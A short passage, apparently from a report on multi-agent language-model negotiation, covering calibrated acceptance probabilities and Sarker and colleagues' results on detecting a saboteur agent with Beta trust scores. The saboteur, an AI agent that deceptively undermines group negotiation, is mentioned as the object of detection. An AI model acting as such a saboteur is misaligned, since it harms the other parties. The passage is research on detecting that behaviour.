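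Good decisions here would also need calibrated probabilities. Suppose the hard bargainer can settle for a deal worth 77 or make one last proposal worth 92, and gets 62 if no deal is reached. Holding out is better only if the last proposal has more than a 50% chance of passing, since (77 − 62)/(92 − 62) = 0.5. All three other honest agents must accept it, so if each does so independently with probability 0.8, the chance is 51%, but with probability 0.55 it is only 17%. The Beta variant gave honest agents scores of 0.75 to 0.80, but agents voted for honest parties' proposals only 48% to 60% of the time, so an agent that read the scores as chances of acceptance could hold out when it should settle.

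Sarker and colleagues also recalculated the Beta scores with forgetting factors of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. The average detection rates were 86.5%, 89.8%, 91.0% and 89.8%, so the choice of 0.9 was not critical. The starting score mattered more for detection. With free-form scores and instructions, Grok identified the saboteur 14 percentage points more often when trust started at 0.1 than at 0.9. The agreement rates were 51.5% and 53.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.
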